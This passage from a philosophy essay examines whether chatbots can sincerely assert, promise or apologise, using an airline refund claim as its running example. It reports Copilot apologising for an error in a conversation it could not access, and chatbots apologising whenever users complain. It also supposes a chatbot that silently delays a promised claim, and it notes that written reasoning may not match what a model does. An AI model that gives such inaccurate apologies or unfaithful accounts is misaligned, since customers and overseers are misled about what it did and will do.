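He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the first step. Church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Someone who knew only this couldn't tell whether prayer brings rain or whether, as the economists who studied the records think, droughts lead to both prayers and, eventually, rain.

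If Tiehen is right, the chatbot might really intend to submit the claim on Friday and still be unable to tell anyone that it does. Its sentence would have its usual English meaning, but the chatbot wouldn't mean anything by it. The gap between having an intention and expressing it would be much wider than it is for the cyclist or the smoker.

The argument has weak points, some of which Tiehen acknowledges. Other researchers think that models can reason about causes. Developers also train many models by rewarding the results of their actions, which gives the models more than correlations to learn from. On questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, nested up to six levels deep, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people 82%. Tiehen replies that a model could do this by learning how words such as "believe" and "want" go together, without understanding the states they name.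 The fifth step also depends on a disputed theory of speech acts. On a rival theory, a speaker asserts something by expressing a belief, whether or not she has any thoughts about her listener's mind. Leighton notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit communicates well without complicated intentions about the listener's mind.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) reach a similar conclusion about one kind of speech act, the apology. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that he had lost $130 because of a wrong answer it had given him some days before. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, although it had no access to any earlier conversation. They compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the fullest kind of apology, in which a person accepts blame, feels regret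 and commits to not doing the same thing again. Because of that commitment, the apology is partly a statement of intention.

They argue that chatbots lack both the first-person beliefs and the moral agency that apologies require. Many chatbots remember nothing from one conversation to the next, so they can't make plans or sustain a relationship. Even if a chatbot did better after apologising, that wouldn't show that its apology expressed a decision.

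The point about memory would also count against K.C., who couldn't keep a plan until the next day. Yet he understood that someone who regrets a thing should try to put it right, and if he had apologised to his cousin for missing her birthday, few people would have called the apology empty. A better reason to doubt chatbots' apologies is that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they have done anything wrong. If someone had complained that K.C. hadn't phoned, he could at least have asked whether he had really said he would.

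Magnus and colleagues accept that pretending a chatbot makes assertions may be useful. A customer can treat its answer as testimony because she wants to know about the world, for instance whether the airport is open. When she pretends that it is apologising, she only adds to a fiction about the chatbot. They allow, however, that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors in future, which would be worth knowing. By the same reasoning, pretending that "I will submit your claim on Friday" is a promise is useful only if the sentence is a good guide to what will happen on Friday.

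### Putting the four questions to the airline

The customer could ask the airline the same four questions that a colleague might ask someone who says she will be at a meeting.

The third question, about grounds, is the easiest for the airline to answer. It can look up how many of the last thousand claims the chatbot handled were submitted on time. If 970 were, that is a better reason to expect the claim to be submitted on Friday than anything the chatbot could add, because models predict their own behaviour poorly. On this question, those who think it is enough for the deployer to be answerable are clearly right, and their answer doesn't depend on whether the chatbot can perform speech acts.

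She can also sensibly ask the airline, "Do you mean it?" Suppose the airline knew the chatbot was telling customers "I will submit your claim" but had never connected it to the claims system. The airline would then be misleading customers about what was going to happen, much as the directors in Edgington's case misled investors about the loan. On Tiehen's view, the chatbot itself was neither sincere nor insincere, because it performed no speech act. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that people back up a claim to sincerity by acting in keeping with the state of mind they profess, and that a chatbot has no such state.

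When the customer asks why nobody submitted the claim, the airline can do most of what she wants. It can submit the claim late and waive the deadline, or pay her what she lost. It can change the software and warn other customers whose claims may not have been submitted. It can also apologise, because its employees can regret what happened and commit the company to preventing a repeat. The airline can do all this even if it didn't know of the chatbot's "promise" beforehand. It must pay because it gave customers a chatbot they would reasonably rely on and didn't take enough care over it.

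Compensation doesn't always match what the chatbot undertook. It did in Moffatt's case, because Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, so the damages came to what the refund would have been. But suppose the chatbot had promised free flights for life to a customer who complained about a delay. If she had spent nothing in reliance on the promise, the airline would owe her little or nothing under the principle of loss prevention. Löhr can fairly say that somebody seems to have promised her flights that nobody has to provide. Nickel's formula allows for this, since he says that responsibility may lie with nobody, and it isn't obvious that she has lost anything she was entitled to.

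### Reasons the airline doesn't have

The remaining question is why the chatbot was going to submit the claim on Friday. If the airline processes all refund claims on Fridays, it can answer fully, because the reasons are its own. But suppose the chatbot set Friday for this customer and then put her claim off. An employee can find in the chatbot's written reasoning that it gave priority to a passenger who was flying sooner. The employee can judge whether that was a good reason for the delay, and the airline can adopt it as policy, but the employee can't tell the customer whether it was why the chatbot delayed her claim, since a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what it does.

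The airline can't say what, if anything, the chatbot saw in delaying the customer's claim, any more than the owner of Hieronymi's badly trained dog can give reasons for what the dog did. Unlike the dog, though, a chatbot can produce sentences that look like reasons. Monti suggests that chatbots could show which training texts most influenced an answer, instead of generating another plausible sentence about it. That would help a little, because the customer would know more about where the answer came from, but she still wouldn't know what the chatbot saw in the delay, if anything.

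With a human clerk, she would have had both payment from the airline and an explanation from the clerk, who could have said that he forgot or that he thought the other passenger needed the money more. With the chatbot, she is missing an explanation only if it has reasons. If it has none, asking for them makes no more sense than asking for the reasons behind a muscle spasm, and the airline has left out nothing that anyone could have told her. If it has reasons, it is answerable for the delay by Hieronymi's standard, however little the airline can find out about them.

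Löhr's gap therefore exists only if the machine has reasons of its own. His example assumes that it does, since he says that Amazon lacks access to the reasons behind Alexa's failure. Even then, his wider notion of responsibility would fit answerability better than accountability, because the chatbot has no money to compensate anyone. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add, in a passage Löhr quotes, that losing credibility is no sanction for a system without interests, because nothing is bad for it. The customer could ask such a chatbot to explain itself, but she would still have to seek compensation from the airline.
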